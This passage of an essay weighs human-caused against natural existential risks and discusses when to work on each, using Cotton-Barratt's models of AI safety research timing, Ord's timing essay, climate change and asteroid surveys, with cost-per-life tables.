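The most serious objection to the second premise is that it compares an estimate of natural risk based on 200,000 years of human survival with an estimate of human-caused risk based on opinions about events that have never happened. Sceptics have several reasons to think that those opinions overestimate the risk.

The people who answer such surveys are unusual. The 2008 respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. In the comments on the tournament's announcement, a reader quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader notes that 51% of the specialists dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

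The wording of questions also affects estimates. According to the same discussion, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the wording probably mattered less for the tournament's participants. The superforecasters could express tiny risks as percentages, since they gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, but nobody has measured how much the wording affected them.

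Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Participants who were better at predicting others' answers also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for AI was 0.088%. Hadshar points out that this skill may only reflect how well superforecasters know one another.

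Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the tournament questions resolved so far, and the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk. Accuracy on questions about the next two or three years therefore gives little reason to prefer the 1% estimate to the 6% one.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from attempts to calculate a risk instead of asking people to estimate it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the danger from engineered pathogens in several ways. They began with the 2008 survey's median of 2% by 2100, which they considered subjective and unreliable. For another estimate, they took an official risk assessment of research on dangerous viruses in the United States, doubled its figure for accidental pandemics to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied by four to cover other countries. This gave a yearly chance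 of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting risk of existential catastrophe over a century is between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500.

They also extrapolated from past attacks. Deaths from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is about *x* to the power −0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is therefore about 0.000014. Assuming one biological attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the risk is 0.0000014 a year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives about 1 in 20,000. All these results are far below Ord's 1 in 30, and most are below his 1 in 10,000 for natural risks.

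Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard these calculations as conservative, because historical data cannot account for technology that would make advanced bioweapons much easier to build. That technology is the main reason to expect the risk to rise, so the calculations are better evidence about past risk than about risk in the coming century. They do show that most of Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics depends on a forecast of technological change.

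### How large an error would reverse the order

Defenders of the second premise can grant that the estimates are too high and still argue that human-caused risk exceeds natural risk. Ord puts human-caused risk at about 1 in 6 and natural risk at about 1 in 10,000, so the first figure would have to be about 1,700 times too high before natural risk was larger. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates. Its first column of results uses Ord's figure for natural risk, and the other two use thresholds from the 200,000-year survival record.

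| Estimate | Error needed if nature is 0.01% | If nature is 0.12% | If nature is 0.69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference, all causes: 19% | 1,900 times | 160 times | 28 times |
| Ord, all causes: 16.7% | 1,700 times | 140 times | 24 times |
| Tournament specialists, all causes: 6% | 600 times | 50 times | 9 times |
| Superforecasters, all causes: 1% | 100 times | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| Ord, nuclear war alone: 0.1% | 10 times | nature is larger | nature is larger |

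The totals include natural risks, but these are too small to affect the comparison much. The last column very strongly favours the sceptic, because it compares a best guess for human-caused risk with a natural risk so high that humanity would have had only a one in a million chance of lasting this long.

An error of 1,700 times is possible, because estimates of single risks differ by more than that. The survey figure for engineered pandemics is about 12,500 times the lowest result that Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated. For AI, Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% by 2120. Ord's estimate for AI is 20,000 times as high, and even his estimate for natural risks is well above Fodor's figure.

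Natural risks would come first, however, only if all the estimates for human-caused risks were much too high. Even if the risk from AI were as low as Fodor estimates and engineered pandemics posed none, Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone would still be ten times his estimate for natural risks. A thorough sceptic could reject that estimate too, because nobody has shown how a nuclear war would kill everyone. The errors may also be linked. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so some people may be inclined to expect disaster.

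The stronger reply is that doubting an estimate is different from being sure it is wrong. If someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that Ord's 1 in 6 is correct, and that otherwise human-caused risk is zero, their overall probability of a human-caused catastrophe is 0.01 × 1/6, or about 0.17%. That is still 17 times Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural risk. To bring the two level, this person would need to be more than 99.9% sure that Ord was wrong. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly argue that when a risk seems extremely low, greater uncertainty about it usually means a higher overall risk.

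The same reasoning cannot raise natural risk very far, because the survival record makes high natural rates almost impossible, but no such record rules out high human-caused rates. Ord's number is hard to defend because evidence is lacking, and for the same reason it is hard to dismiss with 99.9% confidence. The second premise therefore holds up well as a claim about human-caused risks taken together.

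The ranking of individual risks is much less certain. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics are over 300 times as dangerous as all the natural risks apart from disease. The superforecasters put these risks at 0.01% and 0.0043% respectively, so an error of little more than a factor of two would reverse the order. Most of the 1,700-fold margin comes from AI, so someone choosing between work on engineered pandemics and supervolcanoes cannot rely on it.

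## Why present work should go to the risk that comes first

The size of a risk is a reason to work on it whenever it might strike, so the case for working on the earliest risk first has to rest on timing. Ord gives three such reasons in chapter 6 of *The Precipice*. First, people can still work on later risks after the chance to prevent an early one has passed. Second, later risks will probably attract more resources, because humanity will be more powerful and more people will have recognised the danger. Third, it is harder to see what to do about a distant danger, so work on it now is more likely to be misdirected, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness.

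### Soon, sudden and sharp

Ord judges how urgent a risk is by whether it is "soon", "sudden" and "sharp". A sudden risk does its damage quickly. Climate change is slow enough for voters and governments to react as it unfolds, while a fast-spreading pandemic could catch them unprepared. A sharp risk is unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters of the same kind ("warning shots") that would alarm people into acting.

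Soon, sudden and sharp risks are alike in that other people are unlikely to do enough about them in time. By that standard, a distant danger can be more urgent than a nearer one. Suppose a gradual danger will peak in thirty years, after decades of visible damage, and a sudden one will arrive in sixty years without warning. The sudden danger may well receive less work in total, despite the extra thirty years.

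The criteria can also conflict. Nuclear war could start today and would be sudden, but Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the false alarms of the Cold War gave the world plenty of warning. An engineered pandemic capable of ending humanity may be further off, but it could happen without a smaller disaster first. To compare the two risks, we need a way to estimate how the value of a little more work on a risk depends on how much work it will receive.

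### What one more unit of work is worth

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed a formula for dividing work on risks over time, partly in response to an earlier essay in which Ord had favoured building up a field first and leaving most direct work until later. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that only people alive now can reduce the risks that strike early, whereas many others will also be able to work on the late ones. Present workers therefore make up a larger share of those who will ever work on an early risk than of those who will ever work on a late one.

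The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further hour of work on a risk achieves less than the one before. If every hour reduced a risk by the same amount, an hour spent now on a late risk would achieve just as much whether or not thousands of people joined in afterwards, and its share of the total work would not matter. The earlier example of two one-in-ten dangers was an extreme case of diminishing returns, because once one generation had removed a danger, further work against it achieved nothing.

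*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, a discussion on the EA Forum, explains the diminishing returns of research by comparing it to drawing ideas from an urn, starting with the most promising. When researchers have little time, one more draw might produce a good idea that nobody would otherwise have found. Over decades, somebody would probably draw the same idea anyway, so drawing it today makes less difference.

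Cotton-Barratt gets his diminishing returns from ignorance about how hard a problem is. Suppose that solving a problem could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that the answer is equally likely to lie in each tenfold band (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on). Then 100 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success, 1,000 give 50% and 10,000 give 75%. Every tenfold increase in work adds the same 25 percentage points, which means that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work *x*:

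P(success) = *a* + *c* × ln(*x*).

One more unit of work then adds *c*/*x*. In this example *c* is about 0.11, so an extra researcher-year adds 0.11 percentage points if the total is 100 researcher-years, but only 0.011 if the total is 1,000. The total includes all the work that people will do before they need the solution, so a later deadline makes a unit of work today less valuable.

The constant *c* depends on how wide the range of plausible difficulties is. Cotton-Barratt notes that it rarely matters much, since a problem whose difficulty might span six orders of magnitude has a *c* only half as large as one spanning three. He leaves it out of the simple version of his model.

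### The first model

Cotton-Barratt's example was research on making advanced AI safe. He compared a "soon" scenario (*S*), in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" scenario (*L*), in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He left out the possibility that it takes longer still, on the ground that current work would then matter less. His formula for the value of a little extra work on the soon scenario, relative to the same work on the later one, is

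value ratio = [*p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*) / *n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*)].

Here *p* is the probability that humanity will face the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total relevant work that people will do before it arrives. The resources ratio is inverted because one more unit of work is worth 1/*r*.

The probability *p* accounts for the chance that humanity won't survive long enough to face the later danger. This correction is small. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, which would lower *p* for a danger in the next century by about a sixth. In this model, most of the advantage of working on early risks therefore comes from the extra work that later risks will receive.

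Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at his institute. The last row of the table is for his second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*) | Probability of the soon and later scenarios | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(*S*) / *n*(*L*) | Relevance of today's work to each | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*) | Total work, past and future, on the later and soon scenarios | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
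| *h*(*L*) / *h*(*S*) | Work already done on the later and soon scenarios | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the value ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. The median respondent thought the soon scenario about 22% as likely as the later one. But if it happened, an extra unit of today's work would be fifteen times as valuable, because today's researchers understand that scenario better and fewer people will have time to work on it.

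When the total work *r* is uncertain, the value of one more researcher-year depends on the average of 1/*r*. Suppose a problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average total is 550, but one more researcher-year is worth as much, on average, as if the total were certain to be about 180. A chance that nearly everyone will neglect a problem therefore raises the value of working on it by more than you would expect from the average total.

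### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, because early researchers write papers and train students who draw others into the field. His second model assumes instead that a field grows in proportion to the work already done in it, which makes the growth exponential. If someone adds 1% to that total, it stays 1% higher from then on.

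Suppose people have put 100 researcher-years into a problem, and the total doubles every five years. It will reach 1,600 after 20 years and 102,400 after 50. In the first model, an extra researcher-year now is worth 64 times as much if the deadline is in 20 years rather than 50, because the total is 64 times smaller. In the second model, the extra researcher-year raises the starting point from 100 to 101, which raises both later totals by 1%, to 1,616 and 103,424. When success depends on the logarithm of total work, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success at either deadline.

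The length of time until the danger therefore makes no difference. What matters is how much work people have already done, which Cotton-Barratt calls *h*, because one more unit is a larger percentage of a small past total. The formula becomes

value ratio = [*p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*) / *h*(*S*)].

The relevance of today's work also drops out of the ratio, since nearly all the benefit now comes from work that other people do closer to the time. With the medians, the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so extra work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the earlier one.

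The different assumption about growth changes the conclusion. In the first model, the later problem's large future workforce makes today's contribution a smaller share of the total, but in the second, today's contribution enlarges that workforce. The soon scenario's advantage per unit therefore falls from a factor of fifteen to a factor of three, too little to offset its being four and a half times less likely.

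Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions were unrealistic and expected the truth to be somewhere between them. The second model also requires a field to keep growing exponentially until the danger arrives. If growth levels off once the field has attracted everyone it is going to attract, an extra recruit today only helps it reach that size slightly earlier and adds little to the total several decades later.

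The reason a field grows also matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, funding in the effective altruism movement, which supports much work on AI risk, grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, a rate that would double it every 2.2 years. We can't infer the cause from the growth rate alone. If earlier researchers and donors attracted later ones, this supports the second model. If the later ones came because AI was improving or donors' investments were doing well, they would have come anyway, and the first model is closer to the truth.

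### How much rests on a few guesses

Eight people, all from one institute, discussed the probabilities and then estimated them. Each of the other ratios had only five estimates, made without discussion. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's numbers to another's might reverse the conclusion. The next table starts from the first model with its median estimates and changes one thing at a time.

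| Change | Value of soon work relative to later work |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| Highest estimate for the probability ratio (1.7) | 25.5 |
| Lowest estimate for the relevance ratio (0.5) | 1.1 |
| Highest estimate for the resources ratio (30) | 9.9 |
| Lowest estimate for the resources ratio (1.4) | 0.46 |
| Success rises with the square root of total work | 1.04 |
| No diminishing returns | 0.33 |
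| Work attracts more work (second model) | 0.66 |

In the first model, work on the earlier risk is the better choice only if the resources ratio is above about 3. Four of the five respondents put the ratio at 5 or more, and the lowest resources estimate is the only individual answer that reverses the result.

The result is more sensitive to how quickly returns diminish, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that it depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If success rose with the square root of total work, a tenfold difference in resources would make a unit of work only about 3.2 times as valuable, and the two scenarios would have almost equal priority. A problem might also need a minimum amount of work before any progress was useful. If people could not reach that minimum before an early deadline, extra work on the early problem would achieve nothing, however neglected it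 was.

Because explicit models can fail when their assumptions are slightly wrong, Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would naturally neglect early scenarios. People tend to like problems that are close and concrete, which should draw them towards early dangers, but they also hate looking foolish. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, it most likely won't, and in hindsight the chance will probably look close to zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably seem a waste. He thought this fear was probably the stronger of the two, so early scenarios would receive too little work.

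He concluded that the models gave weak support for putting more work into the soon scenario, and that neither scenario was likely to be several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. An unusually good opportunity to help with one could therefore easily be better than a typical opportunity to help with the other, so his conclusions don't establish a rule that the earliest danger always comes first.

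### Extending the model beyond AI

Cotton-Barratt thought many of the same considerations applied to other existential risks. If two risks could both strike this century and today's work is equally relevant to each, the first model ranks them by probability divided by total work. A small risk can then deserve the next unit of work if people have neglected it enough.

We can use existing risk estimates as rough values for *p*. On Ord's figures, the next researcher should choose natural hazards other than disease only if they will receive less than 1/330 of the work that engineered pandemics receive. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is 43%. Two people who accept the model but use different estimates could therefore give opposite advice to someone choosing between these fields.

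The logarithmic rule is also less suitable for some natural hazards. Cotton-Barratt intended it for problems whose difficulty is almost completely unknown, and said people should model the difficulty directly when they know more. Astronomers know roughly how many large near-Earth asteroids are left to find, and can estimate how many of those a given telescope will find.

### The judgement in 2026

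When Cotton-Barratt wrote, almost everyone agreed that AI was much more likely to come later than soon. His soon scenario runs until 2035 and his later one until 2085. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years.

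Ord gives no figure for 2035, but a straight line between his 20% for 2031 and 50% for 2038 gives about 37%. His range also includes a 10% chance of arrival more than a century away, so at most 53% remains for the years from 2035 to 2085. The probability ratio is then at least 0.7, three times the 2015 median. If the other medians still held, the first model would give at least 10.5 and the second at least 2.1, so both would favour the soon scenario. This comparison is rough because Ord's threshold differs from Cotton-Barratt's "roughly human-level" AI.

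The other medians have probably changed too. Ord thinks that governments, universities and civil society still do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. If so, the soon scenario is less neglected than it was. With a probability ratio of 0.7, the second model would favour later work again if the later scenario had received less than about 1.4 times as much work as the soon one.

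Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages because it is more concrete, is more neglected, and addresses the period when society will be least prepared. But he rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects that pay off within a year or two. He wants someone working on each plausible timeframe, with individuals specialising in whichever suits them.

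A commenter on *Broad timelines* replies that most people should still focus on early arrival, partly because work done for an early deadline usually remains useful if the deadline turns out to be late, while work done for a late deadline is less often useful if it turns out to be early. Cotton-Barratt's models leave this out because they treat work on the two scenarios as separate. If the commenter is right, the models undervalue work on early arrival.

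Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, takes the other side on several points. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each one is. One of its arguments for later dates is that people concerned about AI will have had more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Cotton-Barratt treated this growth of resources as a reason to work on the early scenario, because the first model in that analysis measures what one more unit of work adds to everyone else's. Forethought is partly considering how much a growing community could achieve in total.

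The note also considers how well the world would go after a catastrophe is averted, which the 2015 models leave out by assuming that every averted catastrophe is equally valuable. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the world would then go badly for another reason, such as a handful of people seizing power. Two contributors separately estimated that a world without a takeover would be 29% and 54% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, though they say they might easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day. Adjusting for these estimates would reduce Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to about 2.6 or 2.1, which would not reverse his result.

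Forethought's advice on preventing a takeover depends on what a person can contribute. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival. Donors should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because a field cannot usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before it has had time to train people and start new projects. The 1/*x* rule is therefore limited, since an early problem may be badly neglected and still have little use for more money.

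### Is a nearer danger easier to work on?

Nearsightedness gives people a reason to work on near dangers first only if the near future is easier to foresee. When the world changes quickly, a date a few years away may be as hard to plan for as a distant date in calmer times. One could measure the distance to a danger by how much the world economy will grow before it arrives, rather than in years. At 3% growth a year, the economy becomes 4.4 times larger in fifty years. At 30%, that takes less than six years. Someone in the faster world preparing for a danger six years away might have little advantage over someone in the slower world preparing fifty years ahead.

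In Cotton-Barratt's formula, this objection lowers the relevance ratio. If today's work were equally relevant to both scenarios, the ratio would be 1 instead of 1.5, and the first model would still favour work on the soon scenario by 2.2 to 1. The result would reverse only if today's work were less than 0.45 times as relevant to the soon scenario as to the later one. That is hard to believe when both scenarios concern the same technology, because at least as much can normally change by the later date as by the earlier one.

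The objection is stronger if we include the effect of rapid growth on resources. An economy growing at 30% a year would have far more money and labour to put into the early danger, so the later one would have less of an advantage in total work. If the resources ratio fell from 10 to 3 and the relevance ratio from 1.5 to 1, the first model would give 0.66, the same as the second. Fast change can therefore weaken two of Ord's reasons for preferring early risks. It does not affect his point that nobody can deal with an early risk after it has struck.

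Nearness is an even worse guide when the dangers are of different kinds. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, so a detailed plan for governing AI can go out of date within a decade. Astronomers can mostly calculate how a large asteroid's orbit will change, and a survey done today will still help people a century from now. Someone could reasonably know more about how to prevent an impact in 2120 than how to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2035. For dangers like asteroids, nearsightedness gives us very little reason to wait.

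## Later or rarer risks that need work now

Protection has to be ready before a danger arrives, so the work has to start early enough to finish by then. For a danger arriving in 2100, people in 2090 can do all the work if it takes ten years, but if it takes seventy, it has to start by 2030 and can't be left to later generations. Premise 4, that people who live later can deal with the risks that strike later, therefore fails for any danger that takes at least as long to prepare for as the time left before it strikes.

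When a risk's arrival date is uncertain, subtracting the lead time from the median forecast can set the start of work too late. Under the same straight-line reading of Ord's 2026 forecast as before, transformative AI has about a 41% chance of arriving by 2036. A ten-year project started in 2026 would therefore have about the same chance of finishing too late, even though the median date was twelve years away.

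### Which kinds of work should come early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. One of his five factors, nearsightedness, favours delay. He imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another risk was larger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. If she had waited, she would have known better how to use those ten years.

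The other four factors favour an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a group is heading in the right direction, and turning it if not. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists against one particular risk when it should be building up people who could work on any. The sooner someone notices, the less effort goes to waste.
- **Self-improvement** is any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because there are more years in which to use it. An organisation gains in the same way from becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.
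- **Growth** is work that produces more work later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do far better, because recruits find other recruits.
- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that must follow one another. Builders cannot put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many of them there are.

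Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. That would require the movement to grow by 14% to 20% a year over the 25 to 35 years he expected to have. He expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to persuade, and warned that growing too fast could change its values or make it collapse.

Serial depth is the strongest objection to premise 4. If a problem needs four studies in a row and each takes five years, the answer takes twenty years, and doubling the number of researchers will not bring it down to ten. Later generations may be richer, but they could not recover the lost time. However, Ord was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

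He concluded that people should build general capacity first and do most specific research later. Money, political influence and committed supporters are useful whichever danger turns out to matter, so nearsightedness hardly affects them. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. He still saw a place for some early research that could show whether a risk was credible, earn academic respect for the subject, or give a movement something concrete to raise money for.

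Ord also wrote that there was "quite plausibly more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st". If he was right, working only on the earliest risks would miss most of the danger. But that would not be a reason to start on the particular dangers of the 2100s, because nobody can see them clearly. By building general capacity, people can start early on late risks without guessing which ones will matter.

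### The advice twelve years later

Ord based his timetable on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so about half the time between his 2014 essay and that date has passed. By the essay's reasoning, the best use of a career should by now have shifted somewhat from recruitment towards specialist work.

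In January 2026, Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the EA Forum to feature, revived the essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* and asked readers whether the movement had divided its resources correctly since 2014. He polled them in the essay's thread on the statement "we should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research". Mjreard leaned towards agreeing, arguing that the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced and that the projects that made it grow had repeatedly lost people and money. Ulf Graf thought more investment in growth might have been worthwhile. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer rested largely on her view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

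Three volunteers are weak evidence, and nobody can test how the decade would have gone with a different budget. The movement's funding grew faster in the six years to 2021 than Ord's hundredfold return requires, but six years is too short for such a return, and the growth may not have come from recruitment.

In 2014, a reader had raised a more serious problem. The movement might break up, or its members lose interest, before the later work began. Suppose a movement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, and loses everything it has saved if it does. Its chance of lasting thirty years is 0.97^30, or about 40%. An hour of recruitment that would have produced a hundred later hours still produces forty on average. But an investment that would have doubled is worth, on average, only 0.8 of the original sum, so the donor would have done better to spend the money at once. Ord's case for early growth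 survives this objection much better than the case for saving does.

The same reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who only talk about it attract others who want to talk. Ord had partly accepted this in his exceptions. The argument suggests that building capacity and doing specific research are hard to separate into an early stage and a late one.

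### Climate change

The EA Forum entry on timing describes climate change as a risk with moderate effects in the near term and potentially large ones later. A climate disaster within the next decade would probably result from an unforeseen climate feedback. The later danger comes from warming that accumulates as industry emits greenhouse gases, which it is already doing.

Work to prevent a harm may have to start long before the harm arrives. Suppose, in round numbers, that the world has warmed by 1.5°C, emissions add another 0.2°C every decade, and an ice sheet begins to melt unstoppably at 2°C. At a steady rate of emissions, the world reaches that point in 25 years. If cutting emissions evenly to zero takes 30 years, the world will warm by another 0.3°C during the cuts, half of what steady emissions would add in that time. The cuts therefore have to begin by 1.7°C, ten years from now, even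 if the sea takes another three centuries to flood coastal cities.

The people in those cities could not undo their ancestors' emissions by cutting their own. This also weakens Ord's point that climate change is slow enough for voters and governments to react as it unfolds. The damage they see comes from past emissions, and by the time it alarms them, the latest useful starting date may have passed.

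Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, regard some of the harm from climate change as nearly permanent, including the loss of species and coral reefs and possibly slower economic growth for all later generations. One argument for waiting is that those generations will probably be richer, with cheaper clean energy and perhaps ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. This argument applies only to damage that people can pay to reverse, which excludes extinct species and ice sheets that have passed the point of no return.

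Ord estimates that the existential risk from climate change is a hundredth of the risk from AI, so the need to start work early does not make climate change the top priority. Cutting emissions may be urgent mainly because of harms short of an existential catastrophe.

### Looking for asteroids before one is coming

Preventing an asteroid impact also takes time. Turning a direct hit into a miss requires shifting the asteroid by about the radius of the Earth, 6,400 kilometres. If we ignore the way an orbit can magnify a push, this takes a change in speed of 2 centimetres per second with ten years' warning, 20 centimetres per second with one year's, and about 2.4 metres per second with one month's.

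Astronomers therefore have to search before there is any sign of danger. The search is a form of course setting, because it shows whether the more expensive stages, deflection and food stockpiles, are needed. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The case for strong longtermism* that most of the expected cost lies in detection, since people would pay for the later stages only if they found an asteroid heading for Earth.

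Asteroid surveys have given people a good reason to put off building a very expensive deflection system. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley cite a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny that a $20 billion system could halve a one in a million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. With 100 trillion expected future lives, that comes to $400 per life saved. According to MacAskill (2022), in *What NASA's Spaceguard can teach us about our uncertain future*, an article for Big Think, the surveys have since cut the estimated yearly risk from 1 in 200 million to less than 1 in 15 billion. This reduction comes entirely from better knowledge. If the deflection system halved the remaining risk, the same calculation would give at least $60,000 per life saved.

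### What the early surveys were worth

NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in the 1990s and had spent $71 million on it by 2012. Before the survey, the chance that an asteroid of 10 kilometres or more would hit Earth in the next century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce that danger by 5%. Multiplying these figures, they estimated that the survey reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion.

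The cost per life then depends on how many people would otherwise live in the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the result as fourteen cents per life saved. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use three estimates of the number of future lives, and the low one gives about twenty cents. The table shows the cost for each estimate and for a much smaller future population that Thorstad calculates. The last column is for finding the remaining asteroids of this size, at an estimated cost of $1.2 billion.

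| Expected future lives | Cost per life, early survey | Cost per life, remaining asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main estimate) | Far below one cent | Far below one cent |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | About 20 cents | About $360 |
| 10^14 (humanity stays on Earth) | About $2,000 | About $3.6 million |
| 4 × 10^10 (Thorstad, 20% risk per century) | About $5 million | About $9 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with anti-malaria bednets costs around $4,000. The early survey costs less than this per life saved in the first three rows, but far more in the fourth.

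Thorstad gets the fourth row by taking the Earth-bound future of 10^14 lives and adding a 20% chance in every century that something else destroys humanity. People saved from an asteroid by the survey would still face every other danger, so they could not expect humanity to last ten thousand more centuries. He also doubts that the population will stay near 10 billion. According to a projection he cites, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. His remaining objection, that some authors credit the present generation with lowering risk in all future centuries, does not apply here because Greaves and MacAskill count only asteroid impacts in the next hundred years.

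The calculations also need checking. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives a cautious estimate of $7 per life for the same survey. He assumes that an asteroid over a kilometre across hits once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected one has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and that 10^13 people are still to come. If the programme costs $70 million, these assumptions give about $42,000 per life. They give $7 only if the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact is left out.

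The survey can be valued without relying on distant generations. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, considers asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across, which might kill a quarter of the world's population, or 1.9 billion people. At the long-run rate of 1 in 5,000 per century, and with a 1 in 20 chance that warning would prevent the deaths, the surveys saved 19,000 lives on average. Newberry puts the total cost up to 2019 at $600 million, or $31,600 per life. The earlier figure of $71 million, which may leave out some costs, gives about $3,700 per life, close to the cost of saving a life with bednets.

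Finding the remaining asteroids over a kilometre across is less cost-effective. Newberry estimates a cost of $75,000 per life saved, assuming that detection would prevent every death. With the same 1 in 20 chance of success as before, the cost rises to about $1.5 million. The search is still worth funding by the standard of government programmes, which commonly value a life at around $9 million, though a donor could save far more people with bednets. As Newberry says, the 1 in 20 is only a placeholder, and doubling it would halve the costs calculated from it.

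### Ordering by starting date and cost

Dealing with the earliest danger first can be a mistake, as a simple scheduling example shows. Suppose one team has to prevent two dangers. The first will strike in 10 years and takes 3 years of work to prevent. The second will strike in 40 years. Protection against it takes 2 years to set up and then, like a newly planted forest, needs another 38 years to become effective but no further work. If the team starts with the earlier danger, the second protection is ready after 43 years, 3 years too late. If it starts with the later danger, the first protection is ready after 5 years and the second after exactly 40, so the team prevents both.

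The better rule is to order work by the latest date it can usefully start. Cuts in emissions cannot wait as long as adapting to a brighter Sun, which can be put off for an immense time. Asteroids have no single deadline, but each year of delay loses a year of protection, so the decision about asteroid work depends on its cost.

We also have to set priorities by cost when there is too little time or money for everything that must start now. The size of the future greatly affected the comparison with bednets, but it largely cancels out when we compare one extinction risk with another. The next table shows how much risk each million dollars removes under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions.

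| Spending | Assumed effect | Risk removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy, $1 billion | Prevents 1% of a 1 in 1,000 risk | 1 in 100 million |
| Early asteroid survey, $71 million | Prevents 0.05% of a 1 in 1.5 million risk | 1 in 200 billion |
| Stronger healthcare against pandemics, $250 billion | Prevents 1% of a 1 in 22,000 risk | 1 in 550 billion |
| Remaining asteroids over 10 km, $1.2 billion | Prevents 0.05% of a 1 in 150 million risk | 1 in 360 trillion |

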